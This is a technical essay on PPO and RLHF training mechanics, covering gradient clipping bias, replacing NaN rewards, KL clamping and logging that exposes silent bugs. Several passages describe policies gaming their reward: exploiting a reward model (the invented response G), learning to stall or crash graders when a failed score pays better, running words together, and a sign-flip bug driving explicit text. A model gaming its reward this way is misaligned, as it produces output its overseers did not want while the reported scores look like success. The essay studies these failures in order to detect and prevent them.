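When the policy and value networks are separate but their gradients are clipped by one combined norm, Adam can restore the policy's average step size but not the relative weight of each batch. If the value errors double in one batch, that batch contributes about half as much to the policy's update, even if its advantage estimates are good. When the networks share weights, Adam divides the sum of the two gradients by its typical size, which comes almost entirely from the value loss, so the policy's part would shrink even without clipping.

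OpenAI's 2019 code put the value function's output layer on top of the policy network, so the value function and policy shared weights. With shared weights, reward whitening is useful because it keeps the value loss on a similar scale across reward models, which advantage whitening cannot do. Retuning the value coefficient $c_1$ could achieve much the same result. At the first step, the value loss sent no gradient into the shared layers because the value layer's weights started at zero.

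Zheng and colleagues trained the policy and the value function as separate models with separate learning rates, and OpenRLHF sets separate gradient thresholds for them. If each model's gradient is clipped by its own norm, the reward scale cannot affect the policy's update through the value function's gradient.

A similar problem occurs outside RLHF. *Reactive Optimizers* (2026) describes software agents that adjust the optimiser during training. One agent traced 17 of the 18 gradient spikes in an image model to the timestep embedder. Because clipping used one global threshold, each spike also shrank the updates to the rest of the model. The agent gave each tensor its own threshold, based on that tensor's recent gradient norms, and kept the global threshold as a backstop.

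### A safeguard or a standing bias

Gradient clipping limits the size of each step, but it also gives less weight to batches with large gradients. Whether this helps depends on why the gradients are large. People who see clipping as a safeguard think large gradients mostly come from accidents, such as corrupt data or a step into a region where the loss changes sharply. But they could also come from batches with unusually useful information, such as the first correct answers to a hard problem, and clipping would then be biased against those batches throughout training.

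Zhang and colleagues supply the best theoretical case for the safeguard. A gradient predicts how the loss will change only near the current weights, and the safe step is shorter where the gradient itself changes quickly, that is, where curvature is high. In a recurrent language model, they found that curvature was higher where the gradient was longer. They therefore assumed

$$\lVert\nabla^2 f(\theta)\rVert \le L_0 + L_1\lVert\nabla f(\theta)\rVert,$$

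where $f$ is the loss, the left side measures its curvature, and $L_0$ and $L_1$ are constants. With a fixed step size, the steps must be short enough for the steepest region that training might visit, which makes them needlessly short everywhere else. Clipping shortens the steps only in the steep regions. Zhang and colleagues proved that clipped gradient descent can be arbitrarily faster than gradient descent with a fixed step size, especially from a poor starting point.

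In RLHF the policy starts from a fine-tuned model, which is not a poor starting point, so the argument may apply better to the value function, whose first predictions can be wrong by several points. The proof for noisy gradients also assumes that the noise never exceeds a fixed bound, so we can conclude little from it about rare batches with very large gradients.

Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, studied what happens without that bound. If there is no noise, clipping only slows training down, because the gradients eventually become short enough to escape it. With noise, they proved that clipped gradient descent can settle at a point where the true gradient is not zero. In the worst case, the length of the gradient that remains is of the order of

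$$\min\{\sigma,\; \sigma^2/c\},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. A smaller learning rate does not remove this error.

Their proof uses an example with two kinds of batch. Take a model with one weight $x$, whose gradient is $x+20$ in one batch in ten and $x$ in the others. The average gradient is $x+2$, so the best value is $x=-2$. With a threshold of 1, clipping cuts the rare gradient to 1, and training settles where

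$$0.1\times 1 + 0.9\,x = 0, \qquad x \approx -0.11.$$

The weight gets only about a twentieth of the way from 0 to its best value. A threshold of 18 or more would remove the bias, because the rare gradient is 18 when $x=-2$.

These results are compatible with the safeguard argument. Under the same curvature assumption, Koloskova and colleagues' proof allows a learning rate of up to $1/[9(L_0+cL_1)]$, so lowering the threshold $c$ permits a larger learning rate but increases the bias. Larger batches reduce the bias by reducing $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is smaller than $c$, quadrupling the batch size cuts the worst-case bias to a quarter.

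The bias also depends on the gradient noise. If the noise is symmetric around the true gradient, clipping leaves the expected direction unchanged. Skewed rewards make this symmetry unlikely. For example, a policy that solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts gets a few large positive advantages and many small negative ones. Averaging over a large batch reduces this asymmetry.

Neither paper answers the question for PPO. Koloskova and colleagues point out that convergence results for Adam do not directly apply to clipped gradient descent, or vice versa. RLHF runs also usually stop long before the gradient would reach zero.

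### Gradient norms in reported training runs

Zheng and colleagues could hardly distinguish PPO runs with different gradient clipping settings. This would be expected if few gradients exceeded any of the thresholds, but also if nearly all gradients exceeded all of them, since Adam would cancel the resulting difference in gradient scale. Telling these cases apart would require the gradient norms from before clipping.

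More recent figures come mostly from pre-training, where the model learns to predict text:

- *OPEN-1B* (2026) used a threshold of 1.0, and clipping took effect on 0.16% of steps after the initial phase, always for a single step at a time. Only two batches in the whole run had norms above 5. Each made the code skip five optimiser steps.
- *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) trained 32 small language models with a threshold of 1. The largest norm was 385, and 4,089 of 11.6 million updates had norms more than five times the recent median. The small batches may have contributed to the high norms.
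- *CAST* (2026) compared clipping methods over steps 501 to 5,000. With the method it proposes, no norm exceeded 1, whereas a run with another method, ZClip, had one norm of 919.

Clipping affected one step in 600 in *OPEN-1B*, so it is very unlikely to have caused a persistent bias. The report suggests that the batches at those steps were anomalous, for instance because they contained few distinct tokens, which fits the view of clipping as a safeguard. But all the runs in *Does the Mixer Matter?* finished with clipping on, and the paper rightly cautions that this does not prove they would have been stable without it.

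PPO may behave differently from supervised fine-tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, claims that gradient norms vary much more in reinforcement learning and that without clipping one bad batch can destroy the model in a single step, but it gives no measurements. The first reason it gives is that some batches have uniformly high rewards and others uniformly low ones, but whitening the advantages mostly removes this difference. Its concern about large probability ratios is better founded, because PPO's ratio clipping does not limit them when a token's advantage is negative and the token has become more likely since sampling. For example, a token with an advantage of −1 that has become ten times more likely has a weight of −10 in the gradient. Even so, with Adam's usual decay rates, an isolated gradient spike of any size moves a model parameter by only about three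 times the learning rate on that step.

The handbook also says that if clipping takes effect on more than 20% of steps, the learning rate is probably too high or the batch too small. Clipping that often is worth investigating, but with unwhitened rewards or a shared norm, the reward scale could equally be the cause.

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) measured the part of the gradient that ratio clipping removes during PPO training of Qwen2.5-7B. This part grew along with the PPO gradient norm, and the paper interprets a large value as a sign that the current policy has moved far from the one that sampled the batch. Some large gradients in PPO may therefore come from outdated samples, which would support the safeguard view. The correlation is only weak evidence, because anything that makes all token gradients larger would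 increase both quantities.

Even if gradients with large norms are usually bad, clipping can miss bad gradients with ordinary norms. *Reactive Optimizers* cites earlier work showing that clipping does not in general protect against wrong labels, and the same should be true of a reward model's mistakes. Once a policy has learned an exploit like G and uses it in many responses, each batch's gradient can have an ordinary norm and still push the policy in the wrong direction.

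### Limiting each token's coefficient

A developer who wants to limit individual tokens needs a different method. Huang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Better Training Signal*, propose Advantage Clipped Policy Optimization (ACPO), which replaces PPO's ratio clipping with a limit on the product of the probability ratio and the advantage:

$$L^{\text{ACPO}}_t = \mathrm{clip}\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\,-\alpha,\,\alpha\big).$$

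The paper sets $\alpha$ to 2 or 3. The objective is flat outside the range, so a token beyond the limit gets no gradient. If all the probability ratios are 1 and $\alpha=2$, G's weight of +2.34 in the invented batch becomes zero, while F keeps its −1.00. Global-norm clipping would have kept the two weights in the same proportion.

ACPO also reverses part of PPO's behaviour for tokens with negative advantages. PPO stops pushing down a token once its probability has fallen by more than 20%, but ACPO continues, with a weight that shrinks as the probability falls. If the token has become more likely instead, PPO keeps pushing it down, while ACPO stops once the product of the probability ratio and the advantage passes the limit. For an advantage of −1 and $\alpha=2$, this would happen at a ratio of 2.

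Huang, Liu and Chen found that the largest positive products came from hard prompts and the largest negative ones from easy prompts. These are presumably rare successes and rare failures, the same samples that a standing bias would suppress. ACPO deliberately removes the most extreme of them, on the principle that the policy learns most from prompts of medium difficulty.

They tested the method on mathematics problems with four Qwen models. The table shows average accuracy over four benchmarks, in per cent, at each run's best checkpoint:

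| Model | PPO | PPO with ACPO | GRPO | GRPO with ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.4 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.3 | 59.7 | 60.6 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.7 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3 | 71.3 | 70.6 | 71.4 |

ACPO did better in all eight comparisons, so removing the most extreme token weights evidently did little harm. That is some evidence against the bias view, at least for individual tokens. However, ACPO lets many tokens move further than PPO's usual 20%, which might explain the improvement. With GRPO and four responses per prompt, no advantage can exceed 1.73, so a limit of 2 removes nothing until a token's probability has risen by at least 15%. The PPO baseline may also have been weak, since in one comparison with Qwen3-1.7B, plain PPO's best score came before training started.

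The theory does not settle the matter either. Huang, Liu and Chen prove that the average squared length of ACPO's gradient is no greater than that of PPO's, provided both methods keep the same share of tokens and the length of a token's $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is unrelated to its weight. Discarding the largest weights would have this effect whether they were noise or the most useful part of the signal. They also derive ACPO from a form of gradient clipping that they prove converges. But that form of clipping scales down all the advantages at each point in the text together, whereas ACPO discards individual tokens, so the convergence proof does not cover ACPO.

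All their runs used AdamW and global gradient clipping with a threshold of 1.0. The experiments therefore test a limit on tokens only in combination with global clipping.

### A test that would separate the two views

A test could start by freezing a policy partway through PPO, sampling several hundred batches and computing their gradients without updating the weights. It would keep one running sum of the original gradients and another of the clipped gradients. If the sums point in the same direction, clipping has mainly changed the step size, which a different learning rate could undo. Otherwise, clipping has changed what the policy learns on average. Comparing the sums of the original gradients from two random halves of the batches would show how much their directions differ by chance.

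This measurement can't show whether a change of direction is good. For that, one could continue training from the same checkpoint in three ways:

- clip gradients at a threshold of 1
- use a threshold so high that it never takes effect
- skip every batch whose norm exceeds 1

Each version would need its own tuned learning rate. An independent judge should compare the resulting policies at equal KL divergence from the reference policy. If long gradients are mostly accidents, skipping them should work at least as well as clipping them, and leaving them alone should work worst. If they are especially informative, the order should be reversed. The policy and the value function should have separate gradient norms, because otherwise the code might skip a batch only because the value function predicted its returns badly.

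The test would be worth running with both a learned reward model and a rule-based checker, because the better threshold could differ between them. Long gradients may come from responses like G when a reward model is used, but from rare correct answers when a checker is used.

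## Whether replacing NaN rewards is neutral

Gradient clipping, score clipping and whitening work only if the reward is an ordinary number. Response H in the invented batch has a score of NaN, and almost any arithmetic with NaN gives NaN. GAE carries H's score back to every token in H. Advantage whitening then takes a mean that includes those tokens, so every token weight in the batch becomes NaN, and the model's weights become NaN after one optimiser step.

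The code therefore has to handle H, usually with a line that replaces NaN with zero. Defenders of this fix see it as routine maintenance that keeps an expensive run going while losing one response. Whether it is neutral depends on where zero falls among the other scores and on why H has no score.

### Where missing and infinite scores come from

Some NaNs come from overflow. PPO computes its probability ratios as exponentials, and a 32-bit floating-point number cannot exceed about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so $e^x$ becomes infinite once $x$ passes 88.7.

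Rounding can have the same effect. Suppose code passes scores through a sigmoid, stores them in the 16-bit format bfloat16, and later undoes the sigmoid with a logit, as *Llama 2* describes. The sigmoid of any raw score above about 6.2 rounds to exactly 1 in that format, and the logit of 1 is infinite. In the invented batch this would happen only to G, the response that exploits the reward model.

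Division by zero is another source of NaNs. If all responses to a prompt have the same reward, standardising the rewards computes 0/0. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, TRL's code for GRPO, adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation, so these responses get an advantage of zero. Averaging over the tokens of an empty response also divides by zero, which TRL avoids by dividing by at least 1.

Finally, a grader can crash or time out. According to a comment in verl's code, a long, degenerate response can make pattern matching or symbolic comparison extremely slow.

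These values often spread unnoticed. *Dealing with NaNs and infs*, a guide from the reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3, notes that adding 1 to a NaN in NumPy triggers no warning. Multiplying a NaN by zero still gives NaN. In *NaN metrics affect reward (even with weight=0.0)*, GitHub user mbronzi-saifh (2026) reported this problem in Prime Intellect's verifiers library, where a metric with a weight of zero, meant only for logging, returned NaN and turned the whole reward into NaN. For the same reason, a mask that multiplies H's loss by zero doesn't drop H.

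### What nan_to_num does to infinities

By default, PyTorch's standard function for these repairs, *torch.nan_to_num*, replaces NaN with 0, positive infinity with the largest finite number in the tensor's format, and negative infinity with the lowest. In 32-bit floating point, those two limits are about ±3.4 × 10³⁸.

A repaired infinity is thus finite but useless as a reward. Suppose H's score had been positive infinity. If the code squares the deviations in 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation overflows to infinity, and dividing by it gives all eight responses an advantage of zero. With more precise intermediate arithmetic, H is an extreme outlier and gets +2.65, while the other seven get −0.38 each. With two such responses, the sum of the scores overflows and produces NaNs again. A running mean would still be above 10³² after a million more ordinary responses.

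The function accepts other replacement values, and one of TRL's loss functions uses it to replace NaN and both infinities with a sample weight of zero. Clipping scores to a range such as −10 to 10 also makes infinities finite, but it leaves NaN unchanged.

### Zero as a verdict on the response

Even replacing a NaN reward with zero gives the response a rating. The table shows advantages computed by subtracting the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. In the last column, every valid score is 4 lower because the reward model's arbitrary zero point has moved.

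| Response | Raw score | Zero before centring | Zero after centring | Zero before centring, scores 4 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | +0.35 | +0.06 | −0.15 |
| B | 1.9 | −0.15 | −0.44 | −0.65 |
| F | −0.5 | −2.55 | −2.84 | −3.05 |
| G | 9.0 | +6.95 | +6.66 | +6.45 |
| H | NaN | −2.05 | 0.00 | +1.45 |

If the code inserts the zero before subtracting the mean, H ranks second-worst in the batch. Inserting it afterwards treats H as average, which places it third in this batch, ahead of B. With the lower scores, a zero inserted before centring makes H the second-best response. A constant shift cancels out only when it applies to every response, and it doesn't apply to the inserted zero or to the fixed score that some code gives to unfinished responses.

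In PPO, the value function's prediction takes the place of the group mean. If the value function predicts 2 for H just before the last token, a replacement score of 0 gives that token an advantage of about −2.

Either of the first two verdicts can apply to the GRPO code in Hugging Face's TRL library, depending on a setting. A reward function may return None, Python's empty value, which the code converts to NaN. TRL documentation hosted on Mintlify recommends returning None for samples to which the function does not apply. The code sums each response's valid rewards, so a response with no valid rewards gets 0. The setting controls whether TRL adds several rewards before or after normalising them. The zero enters before centring if the rewards are added first, and after centring if they are normalised first. A user who changes this setting to balance two rewards therefore also changes the score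 a failed response receives.

Summing only the valid rewards can also favour a response whose penalty is missing. If one function scores helpfulness and another subtracts points for unsafe content, a crash in the second lets an unsafe response keep its full helpfulness score.

### When failures depend on the text

If failures struck at random, the choice would matter little, because no kind of response would gain from them. Slow or crashing graders are unlikely to be random in this way. Let $q(y)$ be the chance that response $y$ gets a valid score $R(y)$. Replacing failed scores with a value $z$ gives the response an average reward of

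$$q(y)\,R(y) + \big(1-q(y)\big)\,z,$$

so the policy learns to avoid failures when $z$ is lower than the scores it would otherwise get, and to cause them when $z$ is higher.

Dropping failed responses has no $z$, but it changes the objective too. Let $m$ be the average reward among responses with valid scores, $\mathbb{E}[qR]/\mathbb{E}[q]$. With $m$ as the baseline, the expected gradient for one prompt is

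$$\mathbb{E}\big[q\,(R-m)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] = \nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[qR] - m\,\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[q] = \mathbb{E}[q]\;\nabla_\theta m.$$

The policy therefore maximises its average score among the responses the grader could score, however few those are. It can raise this average by making its worst responses impossible to score. If grading had failed for F as well as H, the average in the invented batch would have risen from 2.34 to 2.82. Inserting a zero after centring has almost the same effect as dropping the response, since a response with an advantage of zero adds nothing to the policy gradient.

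verl offers an optional time limit for each call to the grader. When a call exceeds it, the response gets a reward of 0.0 and training continues. With rewards of 0 and 1, this treats a timeout as a wrong answer. That seems right for degenerate text, but a correct answer in an unusual form could also make a symbolic comparison slow, and the policy would then learn to avoid that form.

As with unfinished responses, a reward of zero is better than the reward for a wrong answer if rewards are −1 and 1. On a problem that the policy solves a tenth of the time, the average reward is −0.8, so a response that stalls the grader and receives zero gets an advantage of about +0.8. The policy could learn to write the stalling responses that the time limit was meant to contain.

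### Gradients that clipping cannot shorten

If a non-finite value gets past the reward code, gradient clipping offers no protection. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.utils.clip_grad*, the clipping function multiplies every entry of the gradient by the threshold divided by the norm, capped at 1. One NaN entry makes the norm NaN, which makes this factor NaN and therefore every other entry too. Adam's running averages also become NaN permanently, so later batches cannot restore them. If one entry is infinite, the factor is 0, so the finite entries become 0 and the infinite one becomes NaN.

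The gradient norm can also overflow when every entry is finite. For example, the square of 10²⁰ is too large for a 32-bit float. The clipping factor is again 0, so the batch contributes no gradient, but Adam still moves the weights using its average of earlier gradients.

PyTorch's function can instead raise an error that the norm is "non-finite, so it cannot be clipped". This option is off by default in version 2.1, with a note that the default will change.

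Skipping the whole batch keeps the weights intact but can discard a lot of data. If one response in 1,000 fails, about 40% of batches of 512 contain at least one failure, whereas dropping only the failed responses would lose 0.1% of the data. The remaining batches contain only responses with valid scores, so skipping batches has the same selection effect as dropping individual responses.

Skipping a bad batch also leaves its cause in place. Hugging Face's *ppo_config.py*, from an older version of TRL, skips minibatches whose average probability ratio exceeds 10. In the forum thread *Unstable PPO training*, a user training a two-billion-parameter Gemma model reported an average ratio of about 2.4 × 10¹⁵. TRL skipped the batch and warned that the KL estimate was −5,529.82. The run's statistics then became NaN, and the model could no longer generate text. A lower learning rate only delayed the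 failure.

The ratio is so large that the recorded probabilities almost certainly did not describe the distribution that produced the text. A token's ratio cannot exceed one divided by its probability at sampling time, so at least one sampled token must have had a recorded probability below 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Gemma has roughly 256,000 tokens, so if the recorded probabilities were right, the chance of drawing any token that improbable at a given position would be at most about one in nine billion. Generation settings can cause such a mismatch, and TRL's warning suggested checking them. For example, the user had tried a minimum response length, which forces the sampler to choose another token even where the model gives EOS nearly all the probability.

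TRL's newer GRPO trainer corrects for one such mismatch, between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model on it. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, the trainer limits the correction ratio for outlying samples by default, and another setting discards those samples.

### Clamping the KL estimate

A negative KL estimate is not always a fault, because tokens that have become less likely than under the reference policy contribute negative terms. Some PPO implementations nevertheless set negative estimates to zero, as Liu and colleagues note in their paper on reusing the value function:

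$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \;\longrightarrow\; \max\Big(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big).$$

Clamping negative log-ratios to zero changes their average. Suppose the policy gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, while the reference policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The log-ratios are −0.182 and +0.223, and their average is 0.020, which is the true KL divergence. After clamping, the average is 0.112, more than five times as large. Over 100 such tokens with β = 0.05, the penalty rises from 0.10 to 0.56, so clamping penalises longer responses more heavily.

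At the same time, clamping weakens the pull towards the reference policy. PPO code does not backpropagate through the penalty, so the pull depends on the difference between the two tokens' penalties. Clamping removes the first token's bonus, which reduces this difference from 0.405 to 0.223. A developer who lowered β in response to the higher measured penalty would weaken the pull further.

GRPO commonly uses a different estimate, $u - \log u - 1$ with $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, which is never negative and has the correct average. For the two tokens it gives 0.018 and 0.023. It works in GRPO because the code differentiates it as part of the loss. As a per-token reward in PPO, it would barely move the policy here because the two values are nearly equal.

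Clamping also conceals faults. An estimate of −5,529.82 is practically impossible with correct probabilities, so it was a useful warning in the forum user's run. But without clamping, it would have added about 276 points to the reward at β = 0.05, so the batch was unsafe to train on either way.

### Continuing or stopping

The case for repairing scores automatically is strongest when failures are rare. If one response in 100,000 fails, a run of a million responses would stop about ten times without automatic repair, and ten replaced scores can hardly change the final model. verl's reward code scores responses one at a time in the process that drives training, so without a time limit a single stuck call holds up the whole run. A time limit only partly solves this, because verl's time limit works only on the program's main thread and other errors in the grader still stop the run.

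However, always replacing a failed reward can hide a serious fault. An error-handling example in documentation hosted on Mintlify catches any exception, prints a message and returns 0.0, so a bug in the grader would look like a policy that keeps giving bad answers. TRL treats a NaN from a broken reward model the same as a None returned deliberately, and warns only if a response has no valid reward at all. In the forum thread *NaNs in reward fields in `results` dict*, one user traced missing rewards to a bug that had cut every later episode to a single step. Replacing those rewards with zeros would have let training continue on broken episodes.

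In a June 2026 reply to mbronzi-saifh, a maintainer of Prime Intellect's verifiers library preferred raising an error to skipping the NaN, and said the library had dropped support for None because it kept causing problems. Stable-Baselines3 provides a wrapper that can stop the run and report where the bad value came from.

Both sides argue from engineering experience, and neither the code nor the discussions in these projects include a controlled comparison of policies for handling NaN rewards in RLHF. A useful test would be to delete 1% of the scores from a working run, once at random and once only from the longest responses, and apply each policy in both cases. If the analysis above is right, the results should differ mainly when the missing scores come from the longest responses.

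| Policy | Weight on H | What training favours if failures depend on the text | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | None | Nothing, until someone fixes the fault | NaN from the reward model or in the gradient |
| Drop the response | None | High scores when scoring works, however often it fails | Rare failures unrelated to the text |
| Replace with 0 before centring | −2.05 | Avoiding failures if typical scores are above 0, causing them if below | Rewards of 0 and 1 when failure means a wrong answer |
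| Replace with 0 after centring | 0 | Almost the same as dropping | The same cases as dropping |
| Skip the batch | None, and none on A to G | The same as dropping, with more data lost | An isolated bad gradient |
| Re-score | Depends on the new score | The intended objective, if the new score is valid | Overflow, timeouts and network errors |

Of these policies, only re-scoring can recover the missing information, so it makes sense to try it first. The second attempt has to differ from the first, for example by using 32-bit arithmetic or a longer time limit, because a deterministic failure will otherwise recur. For responses that fail twice, a developer can choose a replacement on the reward model's scale and halt the run if the number of repairs passes a set limit.

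## What to log to see the signal that PPO receives

A limit on repairs works only if the code counts them, and every other step between the raw score and the update needs to be logged too. Most of the faults described so far leave the program running and its main curves looking normal. In his lecture on implementation, Lambert warns that the hardest bugs are silent mistakes in the code, not errors in the mathematics. Published accounts of runs that went wrong give some idea of which records expose such faults.

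### A flipped sign

One account comes from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), whose *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* is the paper behind OpenAI's 2019 code. While reorganising that code, they introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, presumably because the total reward includes the KL penalty, and flipping it pays the policy for moving away from natural language. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the penalty's two flips cancelled and the policy maximised

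$$-(r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}) = -r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

Training pushed the policy towards the lowest-scoring text that was still fluent. Labellers were told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon produced nothing else, even from innocent prompts. The team was asleep and found out only after training had finished.

In a run like this, the KL penalty works as intended and the reward that PPO receives goes up, so a log of that reward looks like success. Comparing it with the raw score reveals the bug. Shifting, clipping or multiplying by a positive number never reverses the order of two scores, so the rank correlation between raw and transformed scores for one prompt should be close to 1, but in this run it would have been close to −1.

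That comparison misses a sign flip inside the function that returns the raw score. Running the function on the reward model's validation pairs would catch it, because a reward model with 69% accuracy would appear to have 31%. This is the same check that finds a wrongly read token. A sign flip after the advantage calculation needs a third check, on whether tokens with positive advantages become more probable after the update. When PPO makes several passes over a batch, the second pass already computes the log-probabilities this check needs.

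Reading a single response would also have been enough. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeller halt a bad run, much as any worker in a Toyota factory can stop the production line by pulling the Andon cord. The suggestion implies that labellers saw the text during training but had no way to stop the run.

### Higher reward, worse summaries

In the two 1B runs where Huang and colleagues' policy learned to run words together, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85. Responses had at most 53 tokens, so the policy's probabilities for its sampled tokens were, on geometric average, at least 2.6 and 5 times the reference policy's. At β = 0.05, the KL penalties were 2.5 and 4.25 points. Total reward was still higher than in the other runs, so the raw scores must have risen by more than the extra penalty. If a healthy run had a divergence of 10, the raw scores in these two runs would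 be higher by at least 2 and 3.75 points, compared with a typical spread of 1.7 for reward models of that size.

Either the KL divergence or the raw scores would therefore have marked these runs as unusual. The total reward would not, because it kept rising in both runs even though they failed. Yet Hugging Face's documentation calls the total reward the ultimate objective of RLHF and says it should keep going up if training works.

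Reading the samples explains the numbers immediately. One begins "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". A line of code can track the longest string without a space, but few people would think of logging that statistic before seeing such a sample.

There was also a warning sign before PPO started, because the 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. The 2.8B and 6.9B models agreed with it on about 73% and 77%. GPT-3.5 also judged the win rate, so this disagreement may explain part of the low win rate, although probably no judge would prefer summaries without spaces. The 1B models' overall accuracy against human choices was 63%, which gave little sign of a problem. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 77% across annotation batches, so an average can hide batches on which the reward model is barely better than chance.

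In another surprise from the 2019 project, even human ratings did not reveal that the trained model was mostly copying. Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for the posts and 98% for the articles. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check.

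In this case, raw scores, transformed scores and human preference could all have improved together. Comparing the summaries with their sources revealed the copying. Whether the copying was a fault depends on the goal, because the copied summaries were also the most accurate. They were accurate for 26 of 30 posts and 29 of 30 articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a supervised model.

### Length, perplexity and the tail of the scores

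When a policy collapsed into fixed habits, Zheng and colleagues' reward and loss curves gave no warning, so they compared good and bad runs to find measurements that would. Three quantities changed markedly when scores and human judgements diverged:

- KL divergence from the reference policy, which grew
- response length, which also grew
- perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the policy is about its own tokens, which fell

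On held-out prompts similar to the training data, the score distribution stayed the same through the stable period and grew a long tail after the collapse. The tail is therefore a useful symptom, though perhaps not an early one.

These signs mean little without a comparison. Length and perplexity moved in similar ways early in training under all the methods Zheng and colleagues tried, including the stable ones. They also saw responses improve considerably while the KL divergence stayed close to zero, so a low divergence doesn't show that the policy has learned nothing. They couldn't predict the right score for a given divergence either. Anthropic had earlier reported a roughly linear relation between scores and the square root of the divergence, but Zheng and colleagues found it weak for smaller models.

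Zheng and colleagues chose these measurements using runs whose outcomes they already knew, nearly all with one 7B model. It is unknown how often the same signs would raise a false alarm in a new run. They claim only that the measurements reveal serious failures. Telling apart two models of similar quality was much harder.

### Different batches with the same transformed scores

Suppose a run standardises scores within each batch, and consider three responses at four points in training:

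| State of the policy | Raw scores | Standardised scores |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −1, 0, 1 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |
| Better responses | 3, 4, 5 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |
| Incoherent text | −7, −6, −5 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |
| One exploit in every response | 8.99, 9.00, 9.01 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |

A plot of the standardised mean or spread would be flat through all four. Standardising preserves the shape of the distribution, so a histogram would still show a long tail unless the scores were also clipped tightly. A sigmoid also compresses differences between high scores. With a reference score of 0, it turns a rise in the raw score from 5 to 9 into a rise from 0.993 to 0.9999.

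Lambert's debugging checklist includes checking that whitened advantages have a mean near 0 and a stable standard deviation. Whitening guarantees both, so this tests only whether the whitening code works. It is more useful to log the standard deviation before whitening. If it falls from 1 to 0.1, whitening has started to multiply the advantages by ten.

The list also says that the value loss should decrease. However, that loss grows with the square of the reward scale, even when the value function is, relatively, just as accurate. The share of variance explained avoids this:

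$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G_t - V(s_t))}{\mathrm{Var}(G_t)},$$

where $G_t$ is the return. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a constant one, and negative if the predictions are worse than a constant.

Both the raw and standardised scores are needed to see what the policy learned from A. In the invented batch of eight, adding G to the others removes nearly all of A's weight but leaves its raw score unchanged, so the raw score alone doesn't show the loss.

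### A record for each response

The most useful record follows one response through every step. Here are three responses from the invented batch, in a run that drops failed scores, clips at 5 and standardises the rest. The lengths, divergences and value predictions are also invented. The last two rows leave out the last token's small KL penalty.

| Field | A | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 42 | 53 | 53 |
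| Position read, counting from 0 | 41 | 52 | 52 |
| Token at that position | EOS | EOS | a comma |
| Raw score | 2.4 | 9.0 | NaN |
| Repair | none | none | dropped |
| After clipping at 5 | 2.4 | 5.0 | – |
| After standardising | +0.40 | +2.05 | – |
| KL estimate for the response | 3.1 | 48 | 6.0 |
| Value predicted before the last token | 0.30 | 0.30 | – |
| Advantage of the last token | +0.10 | +1.75 | – |

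The log should include dropped responses such as H, even though they contribute nothing to the update. Without them, nobody can check whether the grader fails more often on long answers or on one kind of prompt. If it does, dropping responses changes what the policy learns.

Storing the token at the position where the code reads the score, as well as its index, lets a person check the position without knowing how the code pads its arrays. Detecting another mistake that Lambert lists requires logging the position where the code *adds* the score. Some code adds it in the last column of the array instead of at the last generated token. If the code then masks padding before it computes advantages, the policy receives the reward model's score only for responses that fill the whole width.

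The record should also include the number of tokens with a non-zero weight. Another bug on Lambert's list includes prompt tokens in the policy loss, and a third includes padding. Either bug will usually make the count exceed the length of the response.

Each log also has to identify the reward model and its version. Huang et al. and Hugging Face both publish PPO summaries of the same Reddit post. One summary scores 2.87 with a 6.9B reward model and the other scores 3.92 with what is apparently a 1B model, so the scores can't be compared.

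### Figures for each batch

Rare events have little effect on averages. Suppose ordinary scores have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.92, roughly like those of A to F, and 2% of the policy's responses start to resemble G, with a score of 9. The mean rises by 0.16, which looks like ordinary progress, but the 99th percentile jumps from about 3.3 to 9. The distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the standardised scores shrinks from about 1.35 to 0.87.

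It makes sense to log the 1st, 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th, 95th and 99th percentiles of both raw and transformed scores for every batch, and a full histogram less often. In a batch of 512, only about five responses score above the 99th percentile, so pooling ten batches gives a steadier estimate. Code that runs on several GPUs has to gather the scores before computing percentiles because percentiles, unlike means, can't be averaged across GPUs.

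The next table links these and other figures to the faults they reveal.

| Fault | Figure that reveals it | What can still look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Sign flips between the reward model and PPO | Rank correlation of raw and transformed scores within a prompt | Transformed reward, KL, fluency |
| Code reads the wrong token | Share of scores from a position without EOS | Reward curve |
| Policy learns an exploit like G | 99th percentile of raw scores, KL per response | Losses, whitened advantages |
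| An outlier squeezes the other scores together | Distance between quartiles after standardising | Mean and standard deviation after standardising |
| Score clipping removes most differences | Share of scores at each limit | Stability of the run |
| A fixed score favours unfinished responses | Share unfinished, and the fixed score's percentile among finished ones | Average score |
| Grader fails on one kind of text | Shares repaired and dropped, by length and prompt source | Average of the valid scores |
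| Whitening magnifies noise | Advantage spread before whitening | Advantage spread afterwards |
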